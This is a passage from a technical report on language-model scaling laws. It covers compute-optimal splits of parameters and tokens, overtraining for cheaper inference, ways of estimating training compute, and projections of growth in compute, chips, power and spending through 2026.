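At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the size penalty by as much as the lost tokens raise the data penalty. Combining the condition with N × D = C/6 gives

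N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every budget. This is the only case in which parameters and data grow at the same rate (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026). The refitted α and β are close but not equal, so the best ratio falls slowly with scale, from 18 at Chinchilla's compute to 16 at 10^26 FLOP.

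### A budget of 10^26 FLOP

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and therefore C = 120N². For 10^26 FLOP, N is the square root of 8.3 × 10^23, or about 0.91 trillion parameters, and D is 18.3 trillion tokens. Other constants give very different splits. The last column below assumes the refit is correct and shows how much of the compute each split would waste, meaning how much less a well-divided budget would need to reach the same loss.

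| Rule | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 law | 21 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 94% |
| Original fit, rounded as published | 0.33 | 50 | 153 | 35% |
| Original fit, unrounded | 0.42 | 39 | 93 | 23% |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 0.91 | 18.3 | 20 | under 1% |
| 2024 refit | 1.02 | 16.4 | 16 | 0% |

The difference between the two versions of the original fit comes entirely from rounding α and β to two decimal places. The 2020 law does worst, but Kaplan and colleagues had warned that it must fail at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. This budget is about 100 times that.

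The refit still leaves the best ratio of tokens to parameters uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP and above. At 10^26 FLOP, that range runs from 2 trillion parameters with 8 trillion tokens to 0.65 trillion parameters with 26 trillion tokens. The best ratio also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work from DeepSeek in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

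This uncertainty affects forecasts of when developers will run short of text more than it affects forecasts of loss. The plausible token counts differ by a factor of three, but with compute fixed, loss changes little near the optimal model size. Halving the refit's optimal model size and doubling its data wastes only about 16% of the compute.

### Why developers overtrain

The optimal model size and amount of data minimise the loss for a given amount of training compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that they are optimal only in this sense. Developers also pay to run the model. A model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to read or generate one token, so a smaller model is cheaper every time someone uses it.

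The refit's best model for 10^26 FLOP has 1.02 trillion parameters and trains on 16.4 trillion tokens. A model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on 41 trillion tokens, which raises the training compute by 26%, or 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. After training, the smaller model uses about 10^12 fewer FLOP per token, so its total compute, including training, is lower once it has processed more than about 26 trillion tokens.

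The compute needed to match the larger model's loss rises quickly as the model shrinks. A model a quarter of the size would need 4.5 times the original training compute. Below about 150 billion parameters, the loss due to limited model size alone exceeds the larger model's entire reducible loss, so no amount of data would be enough to match it.

Many models are trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had about 96 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B about 26, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. Google's Gemma 2 9B had about 890. A.X K2, a mixture of experts, had about 250 per active parameter, but the Chinchilla law was fitted to dense models and applies only loosely to mixtures of experts. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* attributes the general pattern to developers' wish for cheap inference.

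Outsiders therefore can't reliably estimate a model's training compute from its size by assuming the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. At 20 tokens per active parameter, A.X K2 would have taken 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a twelfth of the true figure.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is another reason to prefer a small model, since the model has to generate many attempts at each task. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, notes that a larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer attempts or updates. But pre-training for longer leaves less compute for RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measured this trade-off in models of 20 to 680 million parameters. For the smallest model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

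### Overtraining for repeated sampling

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how to train a model that will get several attempts at each question. They added a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

This G is a fitted constant, unrelated to the G in the derivation. The training budget is 6ND and the inference budget is 2Nk, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts for the same inference compute. The score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A second model, fitted as a check, predicts pass@k directly.

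Roberts's team used 106 checkpoints of models with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Porian and colleagues supplied 85 of them, and Roberts's team trained the other 21 well past the usual ratios of tokens to parameters. When fitted to the 85 alone, the formula predicted the overtrained models' results with a relative error of 2.8%, and the direct model of pass@k had an error of 8.4%.

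They then compared the best overtrained model with the best one near the Chinchilla optimum. Each had a budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token for inference. This inference budget is enough for about 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters, but only one by a model with 901 million.

| Task | Overtrained (parameters) | Chinchilla-optimal (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
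| LAMBADA (finish a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |

The overtrained model scored higher on all eight tasks. At this budget, a model with 37 million parameters trains on roughly 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter. After fine-tuning on example answers, the best overtrained model still scored higher on SciQ, at 66.8% against 57.6%.

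The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the effect at the frontier is not, because Roberts and colleagues extrapolate their curves to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times their largest training budget. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of 27 attempts is right, even if nobody can tell which one. This metric suits programming tasks with automatic tests, and RL, where a grader scores every attempt, but it is much less suitable for a chatbot.

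### Diminishing returns

If developers always split compute optimally, the formula reduces to one input:

L = E + K × C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α+β)

K collects the other constants. The refit gives κ = 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66. Each halving of the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute, or about 2.4 years at the 5× yearly growth of recent years. The original constants give a factor of 88 instead of 49. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that κ is one sixth, which gives a factor of 64, and finds that the Chinchilla data support this.

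The constant multiple applies to equal percentage falls. Equal absolute falls cost more each time, as the refit's figures show:

| Training compute (pre-training only) | Reducible loss, refit | Total loss, refit | Total loss, original fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.736 | 2.553 | 2.553 |
| 10^22 | 0.324 | 2.141 | 2.115 |
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 1.960 | 1.900 |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 1.880 | 1.795 |
| 10^28 | 0.028 | 1.845 | 1.743 |

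Increasing training compute from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.41, while increasing it from 10^26 to 10^28 lowers the loss by 0.035 and takes a million times as much additional compute. Lu (2026) concludes in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that progress along such a curve can continue only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep making compute cheaper.

Diminishing returns in loss don't show that capability has diminishing returns too. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a small drop in loss near its minimum might bring a large improvement in quality. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance on individual tasks can improve, plateau or get worse while the average loss falls smoothly.

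### The irreducible loss

Even a perfect predictor would be unsure how "I really like" continues, because people finish the sentence in different ways. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as this uncertainty, the entropy of natural text. E depends on the collection of text and the tokeniser, and is not a limit on intelligence.

The 2020 law was a plain power law with no term for irreducible loss, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as compute grows. Its exponent for compute was only about 0.05. Pearce and Song show that omitting the irreducible loss partly explains why this is so far from Chinchilla's 0.178. The 2020 exponent describes the whole loss and Chinchilla's describes only the reducible loss, so a forecaster who puts one into the other's formula will get a meaningless result.

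E has to be estimated from the fit, as the loss at which the curve seems to flatten, because nobody can measure it directly. The runs used for fitting all have losses well above that level. In the table, the original fit and the refit agree to three decimal places at 10^20 FLOP, which is inside the range of the experiments. At 10^28 FLOP they differ by 0.10, almost four times the reducible loss that remains under the refit.

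The original constants and the refit come from the same 2022 experiments, but they can lead to forecast dates that are years apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks that some capability will appear at a loss of 1.85. Reaching that loss takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP under the original constants and 3.8 × 10^27 under the refit. That is about 630 times as much compute, or four more years of growth at 5× a year. A loss of 1.80 would take 7 × 10^25 FLOP under the original constants but is impossible under the refit, in which the loss can't go below 1.817.

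### How far a fit can be trusted

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent grows with distance from the fitted range. Uncertainty about the floor adds to it. The formula may also have the wrong shape. Hoffmann and colleagues saw their curve bend at high compute, so fits to the smallest, middle and largest runs gave different slopes. They left the bend out of the law but noted that the best large models might be even smaller than the law implied.

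The Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data. *Skaling* (2026) tested a version in which the two penalties interact. When both formulas were fitted to a sparse selection of runs, the interacting version had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error on high-compute runs far from those used for fitting. When both were fitted to the full set, they did about equally well at that distance, so the choice of runs can matter as much as the choice of formula.

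The runs also need to cover a range of token-to-parameter ratios. If every model in a study trains on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data always rise together and the fit can't separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines this problem, which matters for any attempt to predict an overtrained model from compute-optimal ones. Readers often can't check such choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling-law papers and found that many omit details needed to replicate their conclusions.

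The best safeguard is to predict the results of larger runs before training them. The Marin community, an open research project, did this in 2026 with a set of models called Delphi. *Meta Models* (2026) describes 81 small runs, of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and seven larger runs held out for testing. The largest used 10^23 FLOP, 333 times as much as the largest run in the fit. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the recipe aims for the compute-optimal split rather than overtraining for cheap inference.

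The Delphi team's forecast missed the loss of the seven test runs by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla fit to the same small runs missed by 0.149. The refit's predicted reduction in loss from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP is 0.115, though on different text. So a forecast across a factor of a few hundred can be accurate if it is done carefully, but otherwise its error can exceed the reduction it is meant to predict. The most accurate method in *Meta Models*, a neural network that corrects the Chinchilla fit, had an average error of 0.009. Its error grew from 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP to 0.032 at 10^23, where it was tested on only one run.

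## Estimating training compute and its rate of growth

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the amount of compute used to train it. To use one, a forecaster must know how much compute past training runs used and how fast that amount has been growing. Leading developers rarely disclose their training compute, so most available figures are outside estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic announced that public estimates for its models had often been too high.

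### Two ways to estimate a run

An outsider can count the arithmetic that the model needed or the arithmetic that the chips did:

- training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens
- training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

DeepSeek disclosed enough about its V3 model of December 2024 to try both methods. V3 has 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Each H800 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

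- From the model: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- From the chips: 2.66 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × utilisation = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP × utilisation

The two estimates agree if utilisation was 35%, which is believable because Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30% to 50%. Applying that range to the chip hours alone would give between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is at worst 44% too high.

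Utilisation is unknown, so the comparison can't confirm the exact figure, but it can reveal large errors. For example, using V3's total parameter count of 671 billion in the first formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times what the chips could have done at full speed.

The number format can distort an outsider's estimate here, as it could for A.X K2. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, and combining the chip's peak 8-bit speed with the usual 30% to 50% utilization would make the estimate 1.7 to 2.9 times too high. The error can be larger for older runs. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one chip, where the unreported arithmetic settings could change the estimate by a factor of 4. Epoch AI therefore uses chip time only when it can't count operations.

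Estimates also differ in what they include. Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute together without weighting them, and leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, while the US executive order under President Biden didn't, so the same model could have had two official totals. Similarly, the usual total for a model that learns by imitating a larger "teacher" model omits the compute used to train the teacher. These choices mattered less when pre-training made up 90% to 99% of the total, as it did when the EU drafted its law.

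### When the developer publishes neither

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or the chip hours used to train it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis analysed leaked data suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 30% to 50% utilisation gives a training compute of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

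That narrow range depends on the leak being right. Epoch AI's 90% intervals widen with the amount of guesswork. They extend by a factor of 3 in either direction when only the utilisation is unknown, by a factor of 10 when there is further ambiguity, and by a factor of 31 for GPT-4, because the chips and the duration are also guesses. GPT-4's interval runs from 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any run that Epoch AI knows of.

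When no information about a model's training compute has leaked, Epoch AI can estimate it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute that would produce the model's observed scores. It checks the method by leaving out some benchmarks, and combines the estimate with what it knows about the developer's chips.

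This works only if the unknown model used its compute about as efficiently as the known ones. If the reference models need 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a developer with better methods reaches it with a third of that, the curve will still give 10^26 FLOP, three times the true figure. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI reduced the problem by using only reference models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3. It also warns against using such estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores.

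Another way to estimate training compute is to start from a model's price. The price and a plausible profit margin suggest how many active parameters the model has, and assuming a ratio of tokens to parameters then gives the amount of training data. Vladimir Nesov describes such estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 78 trillion tokens and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov changed the guesses to 450 billion and 60, which gives 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

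The two changes look modest, but together they cut the total by a factor of four. With r tokens per parameter, the first formula becomes C = 6rN², so any multiplicative error in the guessed model size N is squared in the compute estimate.

### The current trend

Forecasters estimate the growth rate by plotting the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. The slope is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. In figures updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates a slope of 0.7 for frontier language models since 2020, which is growth of 5× a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% range of 4× to 6× a year.

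"Frontier" here means the five largest models by training compute at the time. This gives a small sample, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found only 42 such models among language models released since 2020.

Epoch AI also estimates that training costs have grown 3.5× a year, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2×, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth and better chips for the rest. At 3.5× a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to $15 billion in four years, so past growth alone does not show that the trend can continue.

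### How the choice of models changes the slope

Different samples give very different slopes. These come from an Epoch AI analysis of data up to May 2024, in which "notable" models are those with many citations, record results, historical importance or wide use:

| Models | Starting from | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| All notable models | February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
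| Ten largest at the time | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo | 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Meta's largest models | July 2015 | 7× | 5–10× |

The 9.5× growth rate for language models is the most misleading number in the table. Language models started out much smaller than other AI systems and grew quickly until about 2020, when they caught up with the largest. Extending that rate from GPT-3 would have predicted a training run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model at that date, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

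Two unusual systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are enough to move the slope for the largest models from 4.2× to 3.3×. Both played the board game Go, and most of their training compute went into simulated games. They used so much compute for their time that including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

Even without them, growth at the frontier seems to have slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed dedicated clusters. It isn't confident in this explanation.

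Data from a short window can only pin down the growth rate very imprecisely. The estimate for notable models released after February 2022 ranges from 1.5× to 11.8×, even though it covers more than two years of releases. If growth changed sharply in 2025, the same kind of fit might not show it until 2027 or later.

Epoch AI tested its preferred range of 4× to 5× a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, and Epoch AI's estimates for both models fall within those ranges. This is a weak test because the data behind the 4× to 5× range includes both models. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found rates between about 3× and 7× a year, which would have put Gemini Ultra between 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifteenfold range.

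The estimated growth rate depends on the end point as much as the start. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer reports that some people suggest xAI may have reached 10^27, a claim it calls dubious, while other estimates are closer to 10^26. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 averages 3.1× a year with the lowest of these figures, 4.3× with Epoch AI's and 4.9× with the highest.

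### Growth in data and model size

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives no growth rate for dataset size or parameter count, but forecasters can estimate both rates roughly from the largest models whose developers disclosed these figures.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 0.3 trillion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025. That is a 120-fold increase in just under five years, or 2.6× a year. Some more recent models were trained on fewer tokens, such as A.X K2 with 8.2 trillion in 2026 and Trinity Large with 17 trillion. These figures count repeated text each time it is used, so the underlying collections may have grown more slowly.

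Total parameters rose from 175 billion in GPT-3 to 2.8 trillion in Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, about 1.6× a year. Active parameters, the ones used for each token, fell from all 540 billion of those in Google's PaLM in 2022 to 104 billion in Kimi K3 and 33 billion in A.X K2.

The disclosed models are smaller than the compute trend suggests. If tokens grew 2.6× a year and training compute grew 5×, active parameters must have grown about 1.9× a year, unless much of the compute went into something other than pre-training, such as RL. Starting from GPT-3's size, growth of 1.9× a year would have produced a model with about 4 trillion active parameters by 2025, and no developer has disclosed a model close to that size. The closed laboratories may have trained much larger models than anyone has published, but the evidence for their sizes consists of guesses like Nesov's. Some of the compute estimates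 may also be too high.

### GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP.

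GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and disappointed many people. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Meanwhile, developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, with new methods for training models to reason, a developer could cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

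OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was losing customers to competitors and lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for the necessary experiments. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, and the result, GPT-5, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding.

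OpenAI also didn't have enough chips to spare for a run of 10^27 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation, so by the hardware formula, finishing such a run in 90 days takes about 325,000 of them. You's estimate is that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, but it needed many of those to serve customers and run experiments.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months, from a very small base. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training within eight months at that rate, and after that a developer could keep up the growth only by multiplying its whole compute budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. For pre-training alone, You expected no new run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. OpenAI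 released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without publishing its training compute, so outsiders can't check Epoch AI's prediction.

According to Epoch AI's analysis, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which is growth of less than 1.6× a year. The trend of 5× a year describes the largest training runs, and the largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals, and evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5.

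### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss and a claim about training compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports the claim and a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws. Most Claude models released in 2026, including models that pushed the frontier of capabilities, reportedly took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. People had often overestimated the figure. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the compute figure includes post-training.

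Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

This is strong evidence that the best models have not followed the 5× trend. Starting from 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, growth of 5× a year would reach about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP by June 2026. A frontier model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used at most 1/37 of that. That implies growth of at most 1.6× a year since GPT-4, about the rate Epoch AI had found for the best models up to 2025.

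The statement leaves out some important models, though. It applies only to "most" models, and Anthropic released many in 2026. Nesov points out that this wording allows Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The statement also doesn't cover unreleased models, including three from August, September and November 2026 on Anthropic's loss chart, or models from other companies, one of which may have trained something much larger.

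Despite these gaps, the conclusion holds for Anthropic's released models unless the exceptions are very large. Nesov considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP a possible figure for Fable 5, released in June 2026. That would mean growth of 2.3× a year since GPT-4, which is less than half of 5×.

Anthropic uses a lot of compute even if its individual training runs are small. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments, synthetic data and other work. Similarly, Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of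 OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

The disclosure also affects regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models, so some of the most capable models may fall below this threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### What overestimates do to a fitted slope

If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the estimated growth rate is unaffected. It becomes biased if the error changes over time, which is likely because developers disclosed much more in 2020 than they do now.

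Suppose a forecaster has one model for each year from 2020 to 2026, and the estimates lie exactly on a line of 5× growth. Write t for the number of years from the middle of the period (−3 to 3) and e for each estimate's error in orders of magnitude. The fitted slope is then too high by

Σ(t × e) / Σ(t²)

where Σ(t²) is 28. If the estimates for 2025 and 2026 are each four times too high, e is 0.6 for both, and the slope is too high by (2 + 3) × 0.6 / 28, or 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. The true growth rate is 3.9×. Other patterns of error give these results:

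| Estimates that are too high | True growth per year |
|---|---|
| All seven, by the same factor | 5.0× |
| 2026 only, by a factor of 4 | 4.3× |
| 2025 and 2026, by a factor of 4 | 3.9× |
| 2025 and 2026, by a factor of 10 | 3.3× |
| All after 2020, with an error growing steadily to a factor of 10 | 3.4× |

Extending the line makes the error larger. In the case with 3.9× growth, the uncorrected line overstates 2030 compute by a factor of 8, and compute reaches the level predicted for 2030 about a year and a half late.

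Choosing the largest models also biases the estimates upward, because a model can make the list by having an estimate that is too high. If five runs used exactly the same compute, and each estimate has an independent error with a 90% interval of a factor of 10 either way, the highest estimate will typically be about five times the true value. With intervals of a factor of 3, it will be about twice the true value. As developers disclose less, the intervals widen, this bias grows, and the fitted slope rises even if the runs don't grow faster.

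Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year dates from a month before Anthropic's statement. Correcting the Claude estimates may change that figure by less than the table suggests, because the trend uses only the five largest models at any time. A Claude model with a lower estimate could drop out of the sample, and another company's model would take its place.

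## Projecting compute: money, chips, power and time

To judge whether training compute can keep growing 5× a year, a forecaster can split the growth into more chips, better chips and longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year. If both trends continue, the total cost of the chips used in a frontier run must grow about 2.4× a year to sustain 5× growth in compute.

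| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.4× | 54% |
| Better chips | 1.49× | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| All three | 5× | 100% |

The split is rough, since the estimates cover different years and it assumes constant utilisation.

### The longest useful run

A developer that starts training early gets more chip time, but it commits to the training methods, and most of the chips, available at the time. A competitor that starts later can use better methods and chips, and can overtake it.

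Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35×, which makes 4.05× together. Take a fixed release date and a fixed rate of spending. A run of L years has to start L years before release, with methods and chips that are worse by a factor of 4.05^L. What it achieves is therefore proportional to

L × 4.05^(−L)

This is highest when L = 1/ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Other lengths compare like this:

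| Length of run | Result, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

The 18-month run gets twice as much chip time as the 8.6-month run and still ends up 30% behind.

On current trends, frontier training runs reach the length limit in May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. The limit could be from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate at which methods improve is uncertain. If they improve 6× a year instead of 3×, the best length drops to 5.7 months. A developer also gains little by extending a run from six months to nine, so runs may well stop lengthening before they reach the limit.

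Once training runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls from 5× a year to 3.6×, unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer training, compared with a fifth in the table above. With Epoch's estimate, growth would fall to 2.9×.

### Chips, sites and power

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Chips also improve unevenly. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

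These figures measure sales, but the stock of installed chips can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

Computing capacity has grown faster at single sites. The record for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. The table shows the largest training run that each site could finish in 90 days at 40% utilisation, calculated from some of Epoch AI's estimates.

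| Site | Date | Capacity (H100 equivalents) | 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | September 2024 | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | March 2026 | 690,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX, which now owns xAI) | November 2026 | 1.5 million | 4.7 × 10^27 |
| Goodnight (Google) | planned, October 2027 | 2.0 million | 6 × 10^27 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | planned, January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.2 × 10^28 |

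The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's. Colossus 2 alone could finish a run more than nine times as large, so a shortage of chips at one site can't explain why no developer is known to have trained anything bigger. Developers can also spread a run across several sites.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any that will open before late 2028 should already be under construction and visible to satellites. The known plans point to slower growth, raising the record by 2.5× between November 2026 and January 2028, whereas the seven-month doubling trend would have raised it fourfold. Some sites may be missing from these plans, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covers 44% of the world's AI compute.

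The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3× a year. Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated from the slower growth up to early 2025 and projected that the leading system in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. If capacity keeps doubling every ten months, the largest site would pass 9 gigawatts in mid-2029. That is nine times the power of today's largest site, and extrapolating the trend doesn't establish whether a grid could supply that much.

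### Money

Leading developers are spending more on compute every year, and so far their revenue has kept up. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Compute spending has recently grown 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× a year at Anthropic, by You's estimate. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026).

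Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show how thin the margin is. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the third quarter, compute rose to 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's commitments to future compute at $895 billion, more than 20 years of spending at the third quarter's rate, though some of the contracts last as long as 20 years.

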